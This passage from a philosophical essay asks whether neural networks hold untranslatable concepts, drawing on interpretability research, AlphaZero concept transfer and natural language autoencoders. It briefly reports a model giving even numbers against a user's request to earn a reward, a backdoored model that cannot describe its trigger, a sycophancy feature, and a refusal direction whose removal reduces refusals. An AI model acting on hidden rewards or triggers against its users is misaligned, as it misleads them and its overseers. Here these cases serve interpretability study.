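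In a note, Richardson allows that some things may be ineffable even though no language can represent more than ours. He says his stipulations work because language is public. Other people can take up a new word, and it can fit into a network of causal relations with the world. He doubts that we can extend our thoughts in the same way. If we can't, there might be facts that we could say but not think. This would be the reverse of a mystic's insight, which can be thought but not said.

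### Whether naming a content is stating it

Such facts are ineffable in Hofweber's sense only if we can neither say nor think them. Whether they are ineffable therefore depends partly on whether borrowing a name for a content counts as saying it.

Suppose a witness seals a written statement in an envelope. A detective who has not opened it says, "Let T be the proposition that the first sentence in there expresses. T is true." If the sentence says that the manager took the money, then T is true in exactly the possible situations in which the manager took it. On a view that counts propositions as the same when they are true in the same possible situations, the detective has stated that the manager took the money without knowing who took it.

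Hofweber avoids this result by letting the visitor give us names for objects but not for whole facts. Dividing propositions more finely might also separate "T is true" from what the witness wrote, but too fine a division would bring back the trivial ineffable facts about who is hungry now.

The envelope example suggests a reason for the rule. The detective can infer that if T is true, the witness was right about something, but cannot infer anything about the manager or the money, whereas someone who understood the sentence could. This is a good reason to say that the detective has named the content without stating it, and the same applies to someone who uses F. It also suggests that the difference between naming and stating may be one of degree, because the angels could teach us some of the inferences they draw with "flurg".

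Even if naming a fact is not stating it, alien languages may not give us any ineffable facts. Eklund allows that familiar languages may be able to express every coarse-grained proposition that any language can express. Alien sentences might then only present facts we can already state in a different way, as "Socrates is wise" differs from "A". An ineffable fact would require an alien sentence that states something no human sentence states in any form, and our only access to that fact would be a borrowed name. The detective can find out what is in the envelope by opening it or asking someone who has read it. If the angels' word required a form of thought that human minds lack, we could keep passing the word on to one another, but none of us could come to understand it.

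## How one could tell that an untranslated state is a thought

The detective cannot say what the sealed statement means but knows that it means something, because a person wrote it as testimony. Nobody could be as sure that the angels' "flurg" means something, or that an unfamiliar state inside a machine does. Davidson held that we have no reason to treat a creature's noises as speech unless we can translate them. If translation is the only possible evidence of content, the general arguments for untranslatable thoughts may still hold, but nobody could have reason to call a particular state an untranslatable thought.

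Being able to translate a state may not be enough to show that it is a thought, either. Anyone can paraphrase a chatbot's English answers, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that such outputs have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a matching English sentence does not show that an output has content. We would then need other evidence even for outputs we can paraphrase, and we might be able to find the same evidence where we have no matching sentence.

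### An unread script

People already attribute content to writing that they cannot read. The Minoans of Crete wrote in Linear A from about 1800 to 1450 BC. The script shares some 60 syllable signs with Linear B, a later script that scholars can read, so they can guess the sounds of much of Linear A but not what the words meant. According to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a self-taught engineer named Tom Di Mino claimed in June 2026 that the language was an extinct Semitic one, and linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. Even if he is wrong, we know that the inscriptions mean something, because many are plainly inventories of goods.

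Scholars can also study the structure of a text before they know what it means. The Phaistos Disk is another unread text from Crete. Altuntaş (2026) reports on the archaeology news site Arkeonews that Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne gave experimental sound values to the disk's 45 signs and found that the inscription could closely resemble Linear A in linguistic structure.

So we can have good reason to believe that something has content before anyone translates it. Davidson can accept this, because he requires only that a language be translatable. Our confidence that Linear A has content depends heavily on background knowledge. The Minoans were human beings who traded and prayed, and a similar script, Linear B, has been deciphered. It went unread for more than fifty years, until Michael Ventris announced in 1952 that its language was Greek. As Judson recounts in *The Undeciphered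 Signs of Linear B*, the tablets list shepherds, potters and wheels. If a living Minoan had spent years trying to teach us the language of Linear A and we had understood nothing, we might wonder whether the marks were writing at all.

Animal sounds are a harder case because we have less background to rely on. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that sperm whales combine rhythm, tempo and ornamentation in regular ways that vary with context, although much about the purpose of the calls is unknown. We cannot tell from structure alone whether the whales are saying anything, since canary song also has notes, syllables and phrases, and few people think canaries state facts.

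### Carrying information

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what gives a state its content, none of which involves translation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says many of these accounts rely on information, use, or both. On an information account, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge with a certain orientation is in view, so they represent edges with that orientation.

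We could discover that a state carries information, without knowing what the information is about, by finding that the state varies reliably with the input. This is far too weak a test for thought, because Gäb's oven light passes it without meaning anything, and nearly every part of a neural network carries some information about the network's input.

Information accounts also have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a state in a network is active for cats, and also for some foxes at dusk. If the state represents whatever it correlates with, it represents cats-or-foxes-at-dusk, and we can't say that the network mistakes those foxes for cats. Chalmers notes that another philosopher, Harding, adds the condition that a state must be able to misrepresent. Any thought should meet this condition, because thoughts can be false.

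### What a state is for

A state's history can determine when it counts as mistaken. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask why a man's visual experience represents a snake and not just a thin region of black, red and yellow. One answer is that his visual system evolved among dangerous snakes, and recognising them helped his ancestors survive. On this account, the experience is wrong if a coloured rope produces it.

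Many machines have a training history in place of ancestors. Cappelen and Dever imagine SmartCredit, a network that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same network could have estimated people's political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should look for the meaning of "550" in the system's history and its place in our lives rather than in the network's calculations, just as we wouldn't look for a dollar bill's value in its molecules.

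They think existing theories of this kind are too closely tied to human beings, and propose removing what is special to us while keeping enough detail to be informative. To decide how much to remove, they suggest choosing the account of a machine's content that gives its interpreters the most knowledge. This principle makes it harder to attribute untranslatable content, because an account on which Lucie's score means something we can state will usually teach us more than one on which it means something we can't. It is also unclear whether the approach gives familiar machines any content. Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, argues that on this theory the outputs of current language models mean nothing.

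We might sometimes know that evolution or training preserved a state because it tracked something, without knowing what it tracked. We would then have a reason to attribute content to the state before we could say what the content was. In practice, though, people usually discover that a state has the function of tracking something by finding out what it tracks. Training is also a better guide to a system's output than to its internal states, and Cappelen and Dever leave internal states for later work.

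History may not be necessary for thought either. Davidson himself imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that comes into existence by a fluke. Swampman has no evolutionary past but seems to have thoughts, and Eklund takes this to show that a theory that relies heavily on evolution gets some possible cases wrong.

### What a state does

On a use account, a state represents something, roughly, when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Chalmers describes an experiment from 2023 that tests for use as well as information. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a classifier to identify the piece on each square from the network's activations. They altered the activations so that the classifier identified a black piece as white. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board. This is much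 better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the network used the information.

The researchers knew the rules of Othello and could check the board. If they had never heard of the game, they could still have found states that changed systematically as the network received moves, and that systematically changed its replies when someone altered them. That would have been good reason to think the network was keeping track of something. The way a state is used can therefore be evidence that it has content before anyone can say what the content is, although in this example the content would be easy to explain to the researchers afterwards.

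A system can keep track of something without having a thought about it. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" might both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". A system might also represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. We therefore need to know how concepts combine into a proposition, and whether the system treats that proposition as a belief, a goal or something else.

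Some evidence about how states combine may be available without a translation. In 2024 work that Chalmers discusses, Feng and colleagues studied how a language model represents facts such as that Greg lives in Italy. They found that when a name and a country belong to the same fact, their activations share values in a special part of the activation space. They started with names and countries they could recognise, but researchers could look for the same kind of binding among states that nobody can label.

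Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they occur. He borrows a format from David Lewis, in which each entry records that someone believes or desires a proposition, to some degree and at some time, and identifies the proposition by a sentence in our language or the subject's. Chalmers wants to allow for propositions that neither language can express, and suggests that we may need new notation to capture them, perhaps imperfectly. Until someone invented that notation, we could know the attitude and its strength for some entries but have to leave the content blank.

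Such an entry would not prove that the machine had a mind, because Chalmers deliberately uses an undemanding notion of an attitude. Under this notion, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

### The job that contents do

Saying that human standards don't apply to aliens is not enough to defend the claim that they have thoughts, as Cappelen and Dever (2024) show with an example in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. Alex insists that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the position of their quartz crystals.

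Cappelen and Dever answer that anything we call content must do the kind of thing content does, such as explain action or let us assess reasoning. They compare this to asking whether creatures without banks or money could have a recession. A slump in bartering could be one, but a shortage of haircuts could not. They also imagine an AI system that guides the economy and whose outputs have as their contents probability distributions over game strategies. We could count these as contents because they would help us assess how well the system did its work.

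This explains what is wrong with the rock. But Cappelen and Dever state the economic system's contents in English, so it is not a case of untranslatable content. The example shows how we could recognise a strange kind of content once somebody had described it.

### Identifying a state without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues try to do without a description of the state by separating identifying it from interpreting it. Researchers identify a state when they can locate it, reproduce it and change it with stable effects. They interpret it when they can say in human terms what distinction it encodes. An identified state could have a name, coordinates and a long experimental record even if nobody could interpret it.

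Suppose Z is an internal state with the value z, and Y is something that researchers can measure afterwards, such as which tool the system chooses. They change Z by an amount δ and check whether the probabilities of different results change:

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

The word "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. Any large disturbance might affect the system, so they must compare the result with the effects of random changes of the same size. They should also test a promising state on new data, because someone who searches through thousands of states will find a few striking effects by luck.

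Pierucci and colleagues use the term xeno-representation for a state in which a network encodes and uses a distinction that people have no adequate concept for. They would look for a state that stays stable across contexts and has effects of its own, while attempts to describe its meaning remain weak or keep changing. They accept that an effect alone would not show that a state is a xeno-representation, since a state with a clear effect may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

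### Thought or mechanism

A Davidsonian can accept all these experimental results and still deny that the state is a thought. An engineer can locate a valve, adjust it and measure what happens, but the valve isn't about anything. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical state that makes distant words more likely to share a spelling feature. We can describe that effect completely, and it gives us no reason to think the state has any further meaning.

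Even a state with a good English label may be a mere mechanism rather than a thought. Chalmers discusses a feature that is active when a language model is being sycophantic. The feature might be a concept of sycophancy or just a disposition to flatter, since people can be sycophantic without having the concept.

Pierucci and colleagues say that a state represents a distinction if it systematically tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the computation. This definition requires that the state carry information and be used, but not that it could ever be wrong.

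Signs of correction would therefore be better evidence that an untranslated state is a thought. If a Minoan scribe had smoothed out one sign and pressed another into the clay, we could infer that the first was a mistake without being able to read either. Similarly, a network might enter some state early in a task, receive more evidence, leave that state and undo the steps that had depended on it. If it then did better on a task we could score, we would have some reason to think it had corrected an error. A thermostat also reverses what it is doing, so one such change would prove little. The case would be stronger if the state also combined with many other states, including some we could translate, in different tasks.

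But we would also learn something about the state's content from these connections. If we knew which translated states supported it and which ones it supported, a Davidsonian could say that we had begun to translate it. Someone who believes in untranslatable thoughts could reply that connections may narrow down a content without letting us state it. A detective might learn that the sealed statement would clear the manager and still not know what it said.

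A Davidsonian should be willing to count an untranslated state as a thought if it had many connections of this kind, because Davidson allowed for local failures of translation. If nothing in a system could be translated, he would not accept any amount of structure as evidence of thought. People who believe in untranslatable thoughts should accept combination, correction and success as evidence even then, though the evidence would be weaker. They also need evidence that the state is untranslatable, and should give up that claim if a human description correctly predicts the state's causes and effects in new cases.

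Eklund mentions a more general doubt, that talk of an AI system's contents may be only a convenient way of speaking. This doubt applies equally to the states we can translate, so it gives us no special reason to dismiss the ones we can't.

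## Whether neural networks represent distinctions people have no concept for

Trained neural networks are the best place to look for an untranslatable state because researchers can record every number a network computes, change any of them and run the same input again, which they can't do with a whale's brain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts that a network may have concepts with no natural human description, but adds that most research looks for concepts people already understand. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect.

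### Concepts as directions

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. We can treat a list of 4,096 numbers as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space: the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. To measure this, they multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. In three dimensions, for example, if the direction is (2, 0, −1), the activation (3, 5, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, and the activation (0, 5, 4) scores 0 + 0 − 4 = −4.

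Pierucci and colleagues mention a direction in a language model's activations that is connected with refusal. When researchers removed it, the model refused far fewer requests, and when they added it, the model refused more. Other concepts take different forms. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to do calculations with days. But a direction or a circle need not match anything people have a word for.

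### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a network has room for far more distinctions than anyone could describe. They count any group of the network's possible states as a distinction. Three states allow eight distinctions (2³), because each state can be in the group or out of it, and N states allow 2^N. If activations could take any real value, there would be infinitely many states and uncountably many groups. Finite descriptions are countable, even if we include mathematics and computer code, so some distinctions would have no description.

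This argument resembles Hofweber's counting argument for ineffability, but in a real network it shows at most that a distinction is de facto ineffable, like the distances between all the grains of sand. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a real network stores its numbers with finite precision, so it has finitely many states. Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. Its 65,536 bits allow at most N = 2^65,536 states, or about 10^19,728. There are 2^N distinctions among these states but fewer than 2^N descriptions shorter than N bits, so at least one distinction needs a description of N bits or more. Nobody could write that description down, because the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Still, it would just be a list of states, and each state is an ordinary list of numbers.

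The network could not be using such a distinction anyway. A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. Those weights, together with a fairly short program for running them, determine what the model does with any activation. Any distinction that affects the model's behaviour therefore has a description of not much more than 16 gigabytes. Pierucci and colleagues say that most possible distinctions are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show whether a trained network uses any that lie outside human concepts.

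A network's weights still don't give us a translation of its states, because someone could run the program by hand, like the man in the Chinese room, and have no idea how those states relate to the world. So the calculation shows that the number of possible distinctions gives us no reason to expect xeno-representations, but it does not rule them out.

### Searching without a label

Researchers keep finding familiar distinctions in neural networks, such as sentiment, truth and refusal, which may seem odd if networks have room for so many strange ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this puzzle to Enrico Fermi's question about why we have seen no sign of aliens. They answer that researchers have mostly searched for concepts they could already name. For instance, to train a classifier that detects a concept in a network's activations, someone first has to label examples of it.

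They propose starting with the network instead. Researchers would first find a state that is stable and has effects of its own, then map its relations to other states, such as which states lie near it and whether combining two states in a certain way reliably produces a third. They would ask what the state means only after mapping these relations.

A hypothetical neural network might have a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end and then doesn't, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. We could say that all of these involve an expectation that is later revised, but this description might only approximate a more exact distinction that the network tracks.

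Pierucci and colleagues also imagine moving a model's activation gradually from its representation of love to its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. People have no concept of what lies halfway between the two. The researchers think that if the model's writing changed smoothly and in the same way each time, the intermediate states might encode a distinction that people lack.

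This second experiment would be weaker evidence. Any two lists of numbers have a midpoint, and a smooth change in behaviour might only mean that two familiar influences were mixing in different proportions. The model might also never enter the intermediate states unless someone put it there, in which case it would not be using them to represent anything. The first kind of search avoids both problems because it starts from states that occur in the network's ordinary work. All of this is still a research programme, and Pierucci and colleagues leave open whether any network contains a xeno-representation.

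### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides better evidence that a network can have concepts that are new to people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Much of what it learned was already familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports recovering many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

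Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the concepts that were not familiar. They had released an earlier version as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They started from AlphaZero's plans. In any position, its search produces a preferred line of play and many worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v along which the preferred line scores higher than a worse line at every step t:

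v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the worse line, and the dot means the multiplying and adding described earlier. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions in which most of the numbers are zero, to keep each concept as simple as possible. They did not have to decide in advance what a direction meant.

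The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They also chose layers of the network where the activations from AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that those from human games did not. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, even though AlphaZero's board positions were no more varied than the human ones.

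Most of the directions the researchers found were of no use for teaching, so they filtered them out. The first filter tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games to check that the student was learning something specific. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

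The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran human games and AlphaZero's games through the network and measured how closely they could reconstruct each direction from the activations for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept is novel in this sense if it is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, so a human player could already have it but rarely find a use for it.

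They then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters never saw a label or description of any concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the player's solution matched AlphaZero's.

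| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The final score may be a misprint, because the published gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 out of 16. Either way, the group went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, provokes Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, and only then retreats to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better but would lose if Black's pawn had not advanced. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, whereas AlphaZero does it here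 for a long-term advantage. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two. Schut and colleagues describe the concept only roughly and warn that their description may not capture all of it.

The improvement is encouraging, but only four players took part. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If the teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least eight would be gains about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the results vary so much between concepts that the standard error should be at least 0.3 if we treat each concept as one observation, so the average gain is less certain than reported.

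The study also lacked a comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, though the researchers had made this comparison for the student network. We therefore can't tell how much of the grandmasters' gain came from the selected concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced would do so anyway. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since each grandmaster studied different concepts and the sets were small.

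If the result holds up, it shows that a network can develop concepts that the best human players lack, and that these players can learn them quickly from examples. This is much closer to Kuhn's historian learning about phlogiston than to Hofweber's visitor. The study could not have found a concept that nobody can learn, because it selected concepts for being teachable. The five concepts that produced no improvement aren't good examples of unlearnable concepts either, since a player with more time or another teacher might have learned them.

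The grandmasters may not have learned to state the concept, either. They found better moves without receiving a description of it, so some of what they gained may be know-how, like knowing how to apply the word "green". But AlphaZero's concepts may be know-how too, in which case the grandmasters missed no fact by being unable to describe them.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. This drop shows that familiar concepts become harder to detect, but not what replaces them. The deeper layers could be discarding information about the centre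 after using it to choose a move, and keeping only which move is best, a concept people already have.

### Agreement between networks

If separately trained networks learn the same distinctions, those distinctions are less likely to be accidents of training. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

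Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity measures can overstate how alike larger networks are. Activations with more dimensions tend to get higher similarity scores even when they are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper networks offer more chances for a good match by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data.

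 They pair each image with a random caption, calculate the scores again, and count only similarity that exceeds what these mismatched pairs produce.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. On a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the activations, the similarity of a vision model to a language model had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. A local measure takes the ten images that a vision model places closest to a given image and the ten texts that a language model places closest to the matching text, and counts how many belong to the same pairs. On this measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart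 they place them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Researchers still dispute whether only local similarity survives the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real global trend when researchers apply it to the best match across all layers. In one family of language models, it turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared layers at a fixed depth, the correction did not change the trend's sign, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different doubt. It finds that language models agree mostly in how they process their inputs, and attributes part of this agreement to their similar architecture.

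Even complete agreement among networks would not show that humans could interpret them. These measures compare how two networks arrange the same inputs, and both networks could group inputs together for a reason no human understands. Two visitors with sonar might agree perfectly about which echoes are alike, but that would not help us think what they think. Pierucci and colleagues therefore treat agreement between networks and human interpretability as separate questions. Answering the second would require comparing networks with people. We have some reason to expect overlap, because these networks learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote, but this does not show that every distinction the networks share is a human one.

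In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks, contrary to the optimistic view that larger models will eventually share all our concepts. But they also think people can learn many machine concepts if we coin new words for them, and they allow that any concept may be describable at length in existing words. They therefore disagree with the optimists mainly about whether our present vocabulary is enough.

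### Patterns that people cannot see

Hewitt and colleagues also mention adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. For example, a network may classify an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though it still looks like a dog to us. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs in this way, labelled each one with the wrong answer they had aimed for, and trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did much better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict what a photograph shows, although people see no meaning in them. The same alterations often fool several networks, so different networks can share such a pattern.

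This is good evidence that useful distinctions can be invisible to people, but not that they are unthinkable. The patterns are in the colour values of the pixels, and a computer can calculate whether one is present. Someone could state the calculation, though it might be very long. The patterns are like ultraviolet light, which we can't see but can detect with an instrument and think about.

Language models have associations that are just as unintuitive. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word for a small language model so that using it in a request produced a single-sentence answer. When asked for synonyms, the model suggested "lack", among other words. The paper calls such words machine-only synonyms because they affect the model as the new word does but seem to people to have little to do with its meaning. The association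 is strange, but it does not require an unfamiliar concept, because we can describe the word's effect as making answers short.

### Features that nobody can label

The most direct place to look for xeno-representations is among the features that researchers have found but failed to explain. Many of these come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. A typical set contains between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and fewer than 1% are active at once. One feature might respond to mathematical terms, and another to misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". There are too many features for people to inspect, so researchers usually have a language model read texts that activate a feature and propose a label.

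A feature's label can be missing or inaccurate for several ordinary reasons. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to help experts distinguish these causes, and tested it with three experts on 16,384 features. The labelling model may have overlooked a shared spelling pattern, topic or tone. The autoencoder may have split one concept arbitrarily between two features. Or the feature may respond to a mixture of texts with no coherent pattern, which Kim and colleagues call noisy activation.

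A xeno-representation would probably end up in this last category. If a feature tracked a distinction we had no concept for, the texts that activated it would seem to us to have nothing in common, as would the texts that activated a meaningless feature. The number of unlabelled features is therefore very weak evidence of how many xeno-representations there are. Even if every feature had a label, xeno-representations could still exist, because the autoencoder might have missed them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that researchers may fail to find a clean feature for a meaningful variable because they chose the wrong layer, the wrong data or too few features.

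The AlphaZero study suggests a better test. Researchers could take an unlabelled feature that reliably affects a model's behaviour and show a second network some of the texts that activate it. If that network learned to predict which new texts would activate the feature, the feature would be tracking some regularity. Researchers could then give people the same examples, with plenty of time and any tools they wanted. If people could not learn to make the same predictions, the feature would be a much stronger candidate for a distinction they have no concept for than one that merely lacks a label. But people might fail only because the regularity depends on hundreds of small cues at once, in which case they might need only a better memory.

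## How far a network's internal states can be put into words

Labelling a network's features one at a time is slow, and we learn little from a missing label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic took a more direct approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a language model to describe a whole activation in English, and another to rebuild the activation from the description. How closely the rebuilt activation matches the original is a rough measure of how much the description preserves.

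### From numbers to English and back

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. It works like this:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert h into the verbaliser in a place where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description z, a few short paragraphs long.
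3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces an activation of its own, AR(z).
4. Training adjusts both parts to bring AR(z) closer to h.

The quantity that training reduces is the average squared error:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

For a single activation, we subtract each number in the reconstruction from the matching number in the original, square the differences and add them up. If h were (3, 5, 1) and the reconstruction were (3, 4, 3), the error would be 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. The E means we average over many activations and descriptions.

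An error of 5 might be large or small, depending on how much activations usually differ. The researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from always guessing the average, whatever the description. If that error were 10 and the reconstructor's were 3, the fraction of variance explained would be 0.7. The systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

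A description can score well without being readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first train both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This step alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then train for reconstruction, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier writing style.

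### Changing a rhyme

Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Descriptions of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

To test whether the model was planning its rhyme, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

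Δ = AR(z edited) − AR(z)

They then added Δ, at various strengths, to the model's activation at the line break. At high enough strengths, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding anything derived from the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever the original description meant. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the relevant activation. The resulting Δ made odd numbers much more common, although the edit did not introduce the word "odd". The model's behaviour depended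 on small details of the prompt, but the result is good evidence that some of the English corresponds to states that affect what the model does.

### What the description leaves out

A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The score does not show whether the remainder is noise, detail that would take too long to state, or content for which there are no words.

Part of the remainder comes from limited training. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by about the same amount, and nobody has found where this stops. The descriptions are also under 500 tokens long (words or parts of words), and the score fell substantially when the researchers compressed them to two or three sentences. This suggests that some of the remainder is ordinary detail that a longer description could include.

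Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", though they call this speculative. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when researchers can detect it by other methods. But a researcher who identified the trigger could describe it, so the information would not be ineffable for people.

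A description that accounts for 30% of an activation's variance may capture more or less than 30% of its content, because parts that vary a lot may affect the model's behavior less than parts that hardly vary. Researchers could look for important omissions by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and checking whether the model behaves differently. A difference would show that the description had left out something the model used, but not whether a better description could include it.

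### An information budget

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible descriptions of 100 tokens, so one description can convey at most log₂(10⁵⁰⁰), or about 1,700, bits. The activation of 4,096 numbers considered earlier takes up 65,536 bits. It may therefore seem that a 100-token description must lose more than 97% of what is in the activation.

This comparison greatly overstates the loss, because 65,536 bits is the amount of storage space used. A computer may store a colour in 24 bits, but identifying one of the eight shades in the earlier example took only three. The loss depends on the entropy of the states that actually occur, as in Ji and colleagues' formula, and for activations this could be far below 65,536 bits. Many of the stored bits may also record differences too small to affect anything the model writes.

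An approximate reconstruction needs fewer bits still. Suppose an activation consisted of n independent numbers, each normally distributed with the same variance. Information theory gives the smallest average number of bits needed to explain a fraction F of the variance:

bits = (n/2) × log₂(1/(1 − F))

For 4,096 numbers and F = 0.7, this comes to about 3,600 bits, or 5% of the raw size. But the numbers in a real activation are not independent. If nearly all the variance lay along 400 independent directions, about 350 bits would be enough, which would fit in a 100-token description.

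A verbaliser that keeps to fluent English can convey far less than 1,700 bits in 100 tokens, because most strings of that length are gibberish. But a short description can be enough for a reader who already knows a lot. Someone who knows American geography can name the state capital from the word "Texas", and the reconstructor starts with much of the original model's knowledge because it is a copy of that model.

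None of this could show that an activation's content can't be put into words. If describing it took 50,000 bits, we could write a description that long, so the activation would be at most ineffable in practice.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. One described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Another, from the rhyming example, included "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

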